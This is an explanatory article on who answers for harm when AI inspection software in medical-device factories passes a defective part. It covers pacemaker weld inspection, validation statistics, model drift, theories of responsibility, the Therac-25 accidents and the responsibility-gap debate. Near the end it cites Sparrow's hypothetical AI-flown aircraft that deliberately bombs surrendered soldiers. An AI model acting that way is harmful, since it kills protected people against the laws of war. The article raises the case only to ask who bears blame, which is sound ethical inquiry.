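# Accountability for automated decisions in medical-device manufacturing and medical devices

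## How an AI inspection system works and how a defective part gets through

Accountability for automated decisions in medical-device manufacturing concerns who must answer for harm that a machine's decision allowed. Factories that make implants, syringes and surgical tools inspect their products for defects, and some now leave part of that work to software trained on pictures. Sooner or later, such software passes a bad part. If the part fails inside a patient, the patient may want compensation and a regulator may want an explanation. Many people will also feel that somebody is to blame, but disagree about whether it is the firm that made the part, the firm that sold the software, the engineer who tested it or the person working alongside it. Some ask whether the software itself could be responsible. A common remedy is to have a person check or overrule the machine, which may protect patients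 or may only settle in advance who takes the blame. All of these disputes depend on how inspection works and how it fails.

### Why factories inspect parts

Regulators classify medical devices by the harm they could do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses three classes. According to FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, Class I devices present minimal potential for harm, Class II devices present a moderate risk, and Class III devices sustain or support life, are implanted, or could otherwise pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Class III is also the highest class in the European Union, which splits Class II into IIa and IIb. Japan and Canada number their classes from I to IV.

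Pacemakers are Class III devices. FDA's *Product Classification* describes a hermetically sealed can, usually metal, that holds the electronics and connects to leads carrying pacing pulses to the heart. Adams's *How to Detect Laser-Weld Defects in Pacemaker Casings* describes the can as two clamshell halves of titanium, 0.15 to 0.30 mm thick, welded together around the join. If the weld leaks, body fluid can reach the circuits.

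Defective parts that get through can hurt a lot of people even when the defect rate is very low. In 2021, Abbott recalled 61,973 pacemakers in the United States because moisture could get inside, cause an electrical short and stop the pacing, according to the notice published by Lebanon's Ministry of Public Health. MedTech Dive reported 135 injuries and no deaths. The cause was badly mixed epoxy, not a weld. When Abbott first warned of the problem, it had seen malfunctions in 0.049% of the devices made with the equipment concerned, or about one in 2,000.

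People still do most visual inspection of Class III devices. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) cites an estimate that human error contributes to about a third of all non-conformances (failures to meet specification) in device and drug manufacturing. That figure covers every kind of human error, so it doesn't measure how often inspectors miss defects, but it explains the interest in automation. Older machine vision needs an exact rule for each defect, and many of the criteria inspectors apply are hard to state as exact rules. Software that learns from pictures people have already judged doesn't need those rules.

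The example from here on is an invented supplier that makes 1,000,000 welded titanium pacemaker cases a year, 1,000 of which have a cracked weld. All numbers in the example are illustrative.

### From a picture to a verdict

An inspection AI is a trained image classifier that passes or rejects manufactured parts. At the supplier's station, a camera photographs each weld under fixed lighting, and a neural network scores how defective the weld looks in the picture. If the score is above a set threshold, the station diverts the part. Otherwise, the part moves on.

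The network learns to recognise a crack from examples rather than from a written description. Engineers collect pictures that people have labelled good or cracked, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its scores match the labels. *AI Transforms Patient Safety and Tackles Labor Shortages in Medical Manufacturing* (Elepano, 2025), written by a sales manager at the equipment maker ZEISS, describes giving the software hundreds of sample images, finding it perhaps 60% correct on a first test, and feeding the errors back until it does well enough. This is a fair description of training, but the same images should not be used for the final test, because a model will do well on pictures it was trained on even if it does badly on new ones. Zanon Diaz and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to keep the final test set out of development altogether.

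Another method trains a network only on pictures of good parts. The network learns to redraw those pictures, but it redraws defects badly. The difference between the original picture and the redrawn one is the defect score.

Whichever method the supplier uses, it can pass a defective part (an escape) or reject a good one (a false reject). Lowering the threshold reduces escapes but increases false rejects. Zanon Diaz, Siogkas and Corcoran (2025), in *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing*, tried two thresholds on one model that inspects the seals of sterile medical packaging. At the first, the model caught 92.2% of the defective seals, and 93.8% of the seals it rejected were defective. At the stricter threshold, it caught 98.3% of the defective seals, and 84.7% of the seals it rejected were defective.

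The stricter threshold looks like a good trade only because the test set was so unlike a production line. The published figures are consistent only if about half of the test images showed defects, which would mean that the share of good seals rejected rose from about 6% to about 18%. (The stricter threshold came from a rule that should pass about 97.7% of good parts, so it fell well short of its design on the test images.) If the case supplier had the same rates, the stricter threshold would catch 61 more cracked cases a year and reject roughly 117,000 more good ones, or about 1,900 good cases for each extra cracked one. Welds are not packaging seals, and a real supplier would look for a better model before accepting either figure. But wherever defects are this rare, even a small rise in the false-reject rate means rejecting a great many more good parts.

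Only a threshold that rejects every part guarantees that no defective part gets through, so somebody has to decide how many to accept. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, note that the sensible balance between missed defects and false alarms depends on what comes after the inspection station. If a second inspection follows, a manufacturer can tolerate some misses at the first and may care more about waste. If the product leaves the factory next, misses matter more. Too many false alarms are also dangerous, because workers stop trusting the system.

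Once the engineers have chosen a network and a threshold, they freeze both, partly for legal reasons. The result is a locked model, which is trained and tested before use and does not change during use. Manufacturers must validate software that affects product quality, which means showing through documented testing that it does what it is meant to do before anyone relies on it. They must validate it again after any change, which would be nearly impossible if the model kept learning on the production line.

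### How many cracked welds a test needs

Suppose the supplier wants to show that its AI catches at least 99% of cracked welds. No finite test can prove this, so the usual method is to set two numbers in advance. Reliability, *R*, is the share of defective parts that the AI must catch. Confidence, *C*, limits the chance that an AI that falls short of *R* passes the test by luck. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran give 95% confidence and 99% reliability as typical for high-risk inspections.

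If an AI catches each cracked weld with probability *R*, and each catch is independent of the others, then it catches *n* in a row with probability *R* multiplied by itself *n* times. The supplier wants a borderline AI to manage this no more often than 1 − *C*:

*R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(*R*), which is negative and so turns the inequality round, gives the smallest acceptable sample:

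*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

At 95% confidence and 99% reliability, the formula gives −2.9957 / −0.01005, or just over 298. *How To Establish Sample Sizes For Process Validation Using The Success-Run Theorem* (Durivage, 2016) works through the same case and rounds up to 299, because 298 parts would not quite support the claim. The AI must catch all 299 defective parts to pass validation. At 99.9% reliability the formula gives 2,995, so a tenfold cut in the tolerated miss rate requires about ten times as many defective parts.

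An AI that catches all 299 cracked parts in the test may still miss cracks in use. An AI that misses 1% of cracks will pass about 5% of the time, one that misses 0.5% about 22% of the time, and one that misses 0.1% about 74% of the time. The test therefore sets 1% as a ceiling, and a supplier that wants to be fairly sure of passing needs a model with a much lower miss rate. The chance that a particular model is good enough also depends on how good such models tend to be, so 95% confidence does not mean a 95% chance that this one is.

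Durivage describes a second method that allows a fixed number of misses but requires a larger sample. Allowing one miss would raise the sample from 299 defective parts to about 475. He prefers the first method, partly because he considers failures during a validation "extremely difficult to justify".

The assumption that samples are independent deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Quality Digest derives the formula for random samples from an infinitely large lot. If one technician makes 299 cracks in one afternoon with one tool, the supplier's sample is much closer to 299 photographs of one crack than to 299 independent cracks.

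### Why real defects are hard to come by

One in every thousand of the supplier's cases has a crack. To collect 299 naturally cracked cases, the supplier would have to make about 299,000 cases, which would take three and a half months, and find every crack by some other means. Collecting 2,995 would take three years. The supplier also needs separate cracked cases for training.

Wheat and colleagues say defect rates in mass manufacturing are easily below 1%, and cite a public dataset from a Bosch production line with 1,183,747 examples, 0.6% of them faulty. Defective parts are hardest to find at the end of a line, because earlier checks have removed many of them. Some defects show up only in tests that destroy the part.

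The scarcity of defective parts makes an AI harder to train as well as to test. An AI that passed every one of the supplier's cases would be right 99.9% of the time, and *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection* (2026) warns that models can learn this trivial strategy. When Wheat and colleagues compared 14 detection methods, the number of faulty examples largely determined which method worked best, and some methods improved greatly at around 30 to 50 faulty examples. Extra good examples usually made little difference. Their data were simulated points rather than photographs, so the exact numbers may not carry over to welds.

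How small the samples can get is clear from a project with Philips on printing defects in electric shavers. Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, had 50 real defect images from which to generate artificial ones, and 24 real images on which to test the result. Their models told fingerprints from smudges perfectly on 16 of those images. By the formula above, 16 successes out of 16 support a claim of only about 83% reliability at 95% confidence. (They urge caution about the perfect score themselves.)

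A supplier that lacks real defects can make artificial ones, and accepted practice allows this. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran report a guideline under which 25% to 50% of the test parts should be defective, with artificial defects where real ones are unavailable. But some defects are difficult to reproduce, and Wheat and colleagues argue that artificial examples cannot fully replace real ones as long as the two differ. If a supplier validates its AI on 299 laboratory cracks, the result shows how the AI performs on laboratory cracks. Engineers must judge whether that result extends to cracks from the production welder, because the formula cannot determine this.

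### When the factory changes and the model does not

Drift is a change in parts, lighting or process that makes a model less accurate than it was at validation. A locked model, meaning one that is no longer updated, is as vulnerable to drift as any other because factory conditions can still change.

Pacemaker welding provides a real example of this kind of change. *Processing titanium for pacemakers* (Nideröst, 2018) describes how the manufacturer Medtronic found black, soot-like edges along weld seams while testing a new type of laser. Researchers at Empa, a Swiss materials laboratory, identified the black material as titanium nanoparticles and eliminated it by changing the laser's wavelength. The account involves no inspection AI, but a model trained on clean seams would have had no sound basis for judging the black-edged ones.

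Laboratory tests suggest that the loss of accuracy can be severe. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) cites results for PatchCore, a well-known defect detector, which scores 99.1% on a standard set of images but 71.0% on a set where background, lighting and viewpoint change between training and use. On this measure, 50% is no better than guessing. The second set also contains different parts and defects, so drift accounts for only some of the gap, but *SPARC* also cites controlled comparisons that confirm a substantial loss. *SuperAD* (2025) reports a cleaner comparison within one benchmark, in which another model's score for locating defects fell by 51.1% under mixed lighting.

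Han and colleagues also propose a method that corrects for the new conditions using at most eight pictures of parts known to be good. It raised detection scores by an average of 13.8 percentage points on the two image sets built to include such shifts. Someone still has to collect those pictures for each new lot, and in a medical-device factory the correction would presumably count as a change that needs its own validation.

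Suppose the supplier then changes a polishing step, and the finished welds reflect light differently. For the two months before anyone finds out, the AI misses 30% of cracked welds instead of 1%.

Monitoring the AI's reject rate is good practice, but it might not reveal the problem sooner. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) recommends investigating any sudden change in the share of product that the model flags. The supplier makes about 83 cracked cases a month, of which the AI normally catches about 82, and about 58 after the change. If it also rejects 1% of good cases, that adds some 830 rejects a month, and chance alone moves the monthly total by about 30 either way. This variation would hide the 24 missing rejects unless the new polish also changed the number of good cases rejected. To detect the problem reliably, the supplier would have to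 run known cracked cases through the station from time to time or monitor the pictures themselves for changes.

### What manufacturers do at present

Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran describe an industry that mostly does neither. Their account draws on the literature and consultation with experts, not a survey of factories, so it is better evidence of what is normal than of how many firms do it. In 2025 they found that the device industry was at an early stage of adopting machine-learning inspection and that manufacturers treated the models as locked "black boxes". Manufacturers usually kept records of how a model was built in engineering files outside the formal quality system. Existing device rules did not require monitoring after deployment, though the EU AI Act would. Manufacturers generally revalidated pass/fail inspections only if a non-conformance came to light.

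Some tools are meant to explain a model's decisions. A saliency map, for example, highlights the areas of a picture that most influenced the score. Zanon Diaz and colleagues consider such tools useful for investigating a failure but too subjective and too hard to reproduce for formal quality assurance. They would rather manufacturers controlled and documented the data that goes into a model. They also propose a trial of two or three months before validation, in which the AI runs with its verdicts hidden while people keep inspecting, so that engineers can compare the two.

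Some firms do not keep the inspection pictures, because storage is expensive. If a pacemaker fails years later and the picture of its weld is gone, investigators may be unable to tell whether the AI was working as validated when it passed the weld.

### Ten escapes and fifty escapes

The supplier's AI can thus fail in two ways, which will need separate names.

| | Ordinary year | Two months after the polishing change |
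| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases made | 1,000,000 | about 167,000 |
| Cases with a cracked weld | 1,000 | about 167 |
| Share of cracked cases missed | 1% | 30% |
| Escapes | 10 | about 50 |
| Name for each escape | expected miss | drift miss |

An expected miss and a drift miss can leave a patient with the same cracked weld, but they have different causes. An expected miss falls within the error rate that the supplier accepted at validation. The AI performed as its makers said it would, and anyone who read the validation report could have worked out that a few cracked cases would get through. A drift miss comes from an unnoticed change after validation. Nobody agreed to a 30% miss rate, and somebody could have discovered it. Even at the old rate, one or two of the 50 would have escaped, and nobody could say which.

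Several parties are involved between the weld and that patient. The supplier makes the cases and runs the line, using an inspection system it bought from an AI vendor. A validating engineer at the supplier designed the 299-part test and signed the report. A line inspector works at the station, and a quality manager releases each batch based on the inspection records. The device maker finishes the pacemakers and sells them under its own name. A certifier or regulator has approved the device, and a hospital implants it. In the example, one defective case that passed inspection lets in moisture, the pacing stops, and the patient is injured.

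A real production line would have further safeguards. Makers of implants expect welded titanium shells to pass a helium leak test, as Today's Medical Developments' *Laser welding titanium casings of Class III implantable devices* explains, and such a test might well catch a crack that the camera missed. The example omits this test to keep attention on the AI. It also omits defects that no camera could find, such as the bubbles Adams describes, which are trapped inside the weld and weaken it without breaking the surface.

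Some devices also make decisions and act on the patient directly. A pacemaker detects that the heart is beating too slowly and sends signals to correct it, with no one approving each pulse. Certain Boston Scientific pacemakers can also switch into a fallback called Safety Mode when battery trouble makes them restart repeatedly. The switch is irreversible and can interrupt pacing, and the device then needs replacing. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall of Boston Scientific pacemakers* links the recalled devices to more than 800 injuries and two deaths. Automatic decisions like these need not involve a trained model. People have far less chance to intervene in them than to stop a cracked case, which several people handle before it reaches the patient.

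## Five kinds of responsibility, and what happens when many people share a failure

A patient injured by a cracked pacemaker case could ask who was responsible and get four answers that are all true, because each uses "responsible" in a different sense. The welding machine was responsible because it made the crack, and the quality manager was responsible because releasing the batch was that manager's job. The device maker is responsible because it has to pay. Nobody is responsible in the sense of being to blame, because nobody did anything wrong. Much of the argument about AI and responsibility comes from people confusing these senses.

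The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished these kinds of responsibility in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with a story about a drunken sea captain. As captain, the man was responsible for his passengers' safety. He drank every night and was responsible for losing the ship, though he insisted that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning sane. The courts found him responsible for negligence and the loss of life, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. Karin Boxer, in Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, traces four classes through the story: role-responsibility (the captain's job), causal responsibility (the drink or the storms), capacity-responsibility (his sanity) and liability-responsibility, which Hart divided into legal and moral.

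Writers on AI have adapted the list. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) leaves out capacity. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) reports a version from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI that adds the trustworthiness of a person or organisation. Five senses of responsibility matter for the pacemaker case: causing the harm, holding a duty by role, owing an explanation, deserving blame and owing compensation. Capacity, in Hart's sense, is a condition of deserving blame.

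### The five senses

The broadest kind of responsibility is causing a harm, and things can be responsible in this sense as well as people. A storm can sink a ship, and an inspection AI can let a cracked case through. The AI doesn't make the crack, but Boxer points out that failures to act also count as causes. In a drift miss, the change of polish is very probably a cause too, since only one or two of the 50 escapes would have happened without it.

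A duty by role exists before anything goes wrong. Hart used the idea broadly enough to include two friends on a mountain who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. Factories need to assign duties more precisely. *What's my role?* (2024) cites earlier work on critical systems that lists the ways such duties fail: nobody holds the duty, two people hold it, or the holder hasn't been told. Watching a locked model for drift could easily be a duty that nobody holds, because the engineer's work ended with the validation report and the line inspector may not know what the model is sensitive to.

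People are answerable when they owe an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and credits the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, among others, with drawing attention back to answerability. The political scientist Mark Bovens describes it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum may ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose sanctions. The actor need not be at fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) notes that some people have to answer because of their position or because they are able to explain. For example, the supplier's validating engineer owes somebody an explanation of the 299-part test even if nothing was wrong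 with it.

(Philosophers also use "answerability" more narrowly. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) describes David Shoemaker's division of moral responsibility into attributability, answerability and accountability. Here the word means only a duty to explain.)

Liability, or owing compensation, is a matter of law and is easier to determine than whether someone deserves blame. The law can impose liability on people who deserve no blame. Strict liability requires no proof of fault, and vicarious liability makes an employer pay for harm an employee caused.

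### When somebody deserves blame

Aristotle held that people are morally responsible only if they acted freely and knew what they were doing. Philosophers now usually call these the control condition and the knowledge condition. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates the control condition with a laboratory scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, drops a tube of toxin and kills several colleagues. She caused the deaths but doesn't deserve blame for them, although she would if she had dropped the tube on purpose.

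Blame requires more than control and knowledge. On the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, it also requires that somebody did something faulty and that this caused the harm. A surgeon who operates knowing that one patient in a thousand dies of the operation has both control and knowledge, but deserves no blame for a death if the operation was worth the risk and went as it should.

An expected miss resembles the surgeon's case. The supplier knew that about ten cracked cases a year would get through, though not which ones, and it could have set a stricter threshold. If a 1% miss rate was reasonable, given the cost of doing better and the other safeguards available, nobody was at fault. But if a cheap second check would have caught all ten, the supplier was at fault for choosing the limits it validated, and it could hardly defend itself by pointing out that the AI had performed within them.

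In a drift miss, the knowledge is missing, but ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have found out. Greenberg's *What does it say about me* explains that Hart based responsibility for negligence on a person's capacity to have thought or acted differently. The supplier's staff could have run a few known cracked cases through the station after changing the polish, so on Hart's view they are candidates for blame. Some philosophers disagree, usually on the grounds that people who never thought of a risk did not choose to run it. Greenberg notes that their doubts about punishing negligence sometimes extend to civil liability for it.

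The table applies the five senses of responsibility to everyone between the weld and the patient. It assumes that the 1% limit was reasonable and that the supplier had no rule about retesting the AI after a change of polish. Blame has two columns because it differs most between the two kinds of escape. The compensation entries are rough because they depend on the country and the contracts.

| Party | Part in causing the harm | Duty by role | Owes an explanation of | Blame for an expected miss? | Blame for a drift miss? | Owes compensation? |
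| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier | Made the crack and let it through; before a drift miss, also changed the polish | Sound cases and working inspection | The error limit and any process changes | No | Yes, for having no retest rule | Possibly |
| AI vendor | Built the inspection AI | A system that works as described | What can upset the model | No | Only if it hid a known weakness | Possibly |
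| Validating engineer | Approved the AI for use | A sound test | The test and its limits | No | Perhaps, for not saying which changes require a retest | Unlikely |
| Line inspector | Did not stop the case | Whatever checks the job includes | What the inspector saw | No | Only for noticing a problem and keeping quiet | Unlikely |
| Quality manager | Released the batch | Control of records and changes | The release decision | No | Perhaps, for accepting the new polish without a retest | Unlikely |
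| Device maker | Put the case in a pacemaker and sold it | A safe device | The failure as a whole | No | Only if it neglected to supervise the supplier | Likely |
| Certifier or regulator | Allowed the device on sale | A proper review | The approval | No | No | Unlikely |
| Hospital | Implanted the device | Proper care of the patient | What happened to the patient | No | No | Unlikely |

The device maker can owe the patient money in both cases without deserving blame in either. Conversely, a line inspector who noticed the welds looked oddly shiny and said nothing would deserve some blame but would probably pay nothing, because the patient's lawyers would sue a company instead. The hospital may have done everything right and still owe the patient an explanation.

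The entry for the supplier itself assumes that a firm can deserve blame, which *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* allows. Anyone who thinks only individuals can deserve blame has to look at the entries further down the column, where almost every answer depends on who knew what. The vendor may have known that reflections upset the model, the quality manager that the polish had changed, and the inspector that the pictures looked different. Each had part of the warning, but perhaps none had enough of it to see the danger.

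### Many hands and three other barriers

Political theorists studied this difficulty in government before it arose in software. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole organisation. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. In the supplier's case, for example, the chief executive may never have heard of the polishing step, and blaming the whole factory would include people who had no way of knowing. Thompson preferred to ask what each person had caused and willed, and whether that person's excuses are valid.

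The problem of many hands can arise before any harm occurs as well as after it. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* reports that the philosophers van de Poel and Zwart distinguish the backward-looking problem, in which something has gone wrong and nobody can identify who was responsible, from the forward-looking problem, in which a group needs to act together. For example, retesting the AI after a process change takes a vendor who knows the model's weaknesses, an engineer with some cracked cases and a manager willing to stop the line, and it won't happen if each waits for the others.

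Nissenbaum brought the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. She feared that more and more harm would occur with nobody answering for it, and named many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, have since reworked all four barriers for machine learning.

Cooper and colleagues find that machine learning increases the number of people involved in making a system. An AI vendor rarely builds everything from scratch. It may start from a network that another company trained for general purposes, run it on someone else's software and connect it to a third firm's camera. If the inspection system then fails, the fault could lie in any of these parts or in how they fit together. Cooper and colleagues still consider tracing such harms a solvable technical problem.

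Nissenbaum's next barrier is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable. If everyone accepts programmers' mistakes as a natural hazard, nobody has to answer for them. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because some errors are part of a statistical method. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that tests show to be 94% accurate. While it performs as promised, its developers can say that they expected the wrong answers. If its accuracy then drops, they may call the drop a bug too, when the real cause was negligence or a change in the pictures. Similarly, the supplier could describe a miss caused by drift as one of the ten escapes it expects every year. An investigator could catch this only by using records to estimate the AI's miss rate at the time.

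People also use the computer as a scapegoat by stopping at a true statement about causes, such as "The AI passed it." Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a bullet for a shooting. The bullet did the damage, but it had no intentions, and a person fired it.

Her last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim the rights to their products and the income from them, but use their licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what the products do. An AI vendor could keep its model secret and have the supplier sign a contract accepting responsibility for every verdict. The supplier would then have to answer for a system it cannot examine.

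### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 accidents illustrate all four barriers. The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Hospitals in the United States and Canada had 11 of them, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, there was never an official investigation. The standard account, Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), reconstructs events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

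The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target placed between the beam and the patient. This beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position when the stronger beam came on, the beam could hit the patient directly.

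On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against this. AECL left many of them off the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. A single programmer had written the software over several years, reusing code from the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, and AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know about the Therac-20 code. AECL had developed the older machines with a French company. Many people were therefore involved before the Therac-25 had treated anyone, and faults could pass from one product to the next without anyone being able to notice.

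AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure.

A normal single treatment is about 200 rads, and 1,000 rads to the whole body can kill.

| Date and place | Estimated dose in rads | What happened to the patient | How AECL responded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of a shoulder and arm | Told the hospital physicist that the suspected fault was impossible |
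| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would otherwise have needed a new hip | Blamed a switch, but could not reproduce the failure |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Chronic skin ulcer, surgery and minor disability | Wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis, and death five months later | Suggested an electrical problem at the hospital |
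| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's later test | Died three weeks later | Reproduced the fault after the hospital physicist explained how |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April from complications; already terminally ill | Found another software fault |

The Tyler overdoses came from a timing fault. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and for most of that time the software did not register corrections. If the operator finished editing within the eight seconds, the screen showed the corrected entry and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

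The 1987 overdose at Yakima had a different cause. During setup, the software repeatedly added one to a number stored in a single byte, and it checked the turntable's position whenever the number was not zero. A byte can't hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass the number returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" during one of those passes.

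AECL largely treated both faults as bugs, repairing each one as it appeared. After the second Tyler accident, it wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap from the key that moved the cursor up and to tape over the contacts. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. Leveson and Turner argue that because complex software will always contain another bug, engineers have to design the machine so that a bug can't kill anyone. The Therac-20 contained the same timing fault, and at the University of Chicago, where students kept making typing mistakes on one, the fault blew fuses but injured nobody.

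The same reasoning applies to the pacemaker cases. A supplier that dropped other checks because its AI had passed validation would repeat AECL's mistake. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) found that many engineers still had too much confidence in software 30 years later.

AECL made hardware a scapegoat more than the computer. At Hamilton it blamed the switch, redesigned it and claimed to have made the machine at least five orders of magnitude safer, although it admitted it was not sure of the cause. The hospital at Yakima relied on that claim when it ruled out an overdose in the first accident there. Nissenbaum warns that once people have blamed a computer for an injury, they tend to underestimate the part that other people played, and the same applies to blaming the switch. Leveson and Turner consider "computer error" nearly as useless an explanation, since it leaves out the management,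 the missing interlocks and the neglected reports.

The reports went astray partly because knowledge of the accidents was divided among so many people. Each hospital usually knew only about its own accident, and US law did not yet require hospitals to report incidents to manufacturers. AECL knew more. It had investigated the Hamilton accident, and it received formal notice of the Marietta patient's lawsuit in November 1985. Yet in February 1986 its technical support supervisor told the Yakima hospital that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The supervisor may not have known about the earlier cases, but someone at AECL did, and the company had no procedure for following up reports of accidents.

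Ownership without liability fits AECL's case less well. AECL claimed proprietary rights in the software and refused to show users the source code, so the hospitals could not examine what they depended on. But patients or their families sued, and the parties settled. One case settled before lawyers could question the programmer. The settlements presumably compensated the claimants but gave the public no explanation, so AECL could meet its liability while leaving much of its answerability unmet.

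The operator at Tyler was a cause of the harm and had a duty to treat the patient properly, but she lacked the knowledge that blame requires. She turned on the beam, and after the first error message she pressed the key to proceed. The screen showed far too small a dose, the manual did not explain the message "Malfunction 54", and harmless stoppages were routine. She could neither see nor hear the patient, because the room's video monitor was unplugged and its audio monitor was broken. She also explained the accident better than anyone at AECL had. She remembered exactly what she had typed, and with her help the hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, reproduced the fault.

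People at AECL have a weaker excuse for the later accidents. In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent sensor on the turntable. In November, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to remove the operator's option to continue with a keypress after a dose error. AECL did not install the sensor at the time, and instead of removing the option, it reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three. Whoever made those decisions had control and had received a warning. It is unclear from the surviving documents how much each employee knew. Leveson and Turner say they did not set out to criticise the manufacturer.

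### Blame that is hard to trace and blame that is not there

The Therac-25 is therefore a case of many hands. Some people probably deserved blame, but outsiders could not work out who or how much. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes the same point about the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the designers had fitted no warning lights. Because several people were to blame, it was difficult to say how much blame each deserved.

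Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility can be assigned under leading theories and how much, by strong intuition, somebody ought to bear. In a true gap, even a perfect investigation would find nobody who met the conditions for blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that machines that learn can create such gaps. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* argues instead that the gaps people find in AI often come from dividing the work among many humans without settling who answers for what.

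The drift miss looks much more like the ferry. If the supplier logged who approved the new polish, what the vendor had said about reflections and who was meant to retest the AI, an investigator could probably trace the failure to particular people. If retesting was nobody's job, the investigator could ask who should have assigned it. An expected miss is a better candidate for a responsibility gap, since the investigator might find a reasonable error limit, an honest test and an AI that worked as validated. Even then, there is a gap only if somebody still seems to deserve blame for the injury. Otherwise the patient was injured by a risk the supplier was entitled to take, and may be owed compensation but has nobody to blame.

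## The responsibility gap: the argument that nobody is to blame

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, a computer programmer who had turned to the ethics of robots, argued that machines that learn would cause more and more harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone. Philosophers have debated his paper ever since, although the philosopher John Danaher called it "an obscure article in an obscure journal" (The Irish Times, 2023). An expected miss at the case supplier at first seems to be the kind of harm Matthias described.

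### Matthias's argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who relies on it takes responsibility for the results. If the machine does something the manual doesn't allow for, the manufacturer is responsible. The manual doesn't have to be written down. Everybody knows what a candle does, so a man who burns his house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. The operator is responsible because he has control, which the manual gives him by making the machine predictable.

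His argument about learning machines then runs roughly as follows:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The makers and operators of learning machines cannot predict or control everything those machines do.
3. It is therefore unfair to blame them for what they could not predict or control.
4. Society will use such machines anyway, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

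Matthias spends most of the paper on the second step, arguing that programmers lose control gradually. A programmer who writes ordinary code line by line can inspect every instruction, so any error is theirs. A neural network contains no list of rules to inspect, and its trainers can only feed it test patterns and watch what it does. Systems that keep learning in use are even harder to check, because they may have changed by the time anyone has tested them. They also learn by trial and error, so some errors are part of how they work.

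One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns from the traffic in a building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but it could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling the system without a proper warning. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child.

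Matthias acknowledges that blameless accidents happened before machines could learn. If a technician on Earth steers a rover into a hole on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, nobody is responsible and society absorbs the loss. He worries that such cases will become common enough to undermine both ordinary morality and the law of liability.

### Why Sparrow clears the programmer and the commander

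In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an aircraft, flown by an AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has reasons for doing this, though not good ones. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial when the pilot is an AI.

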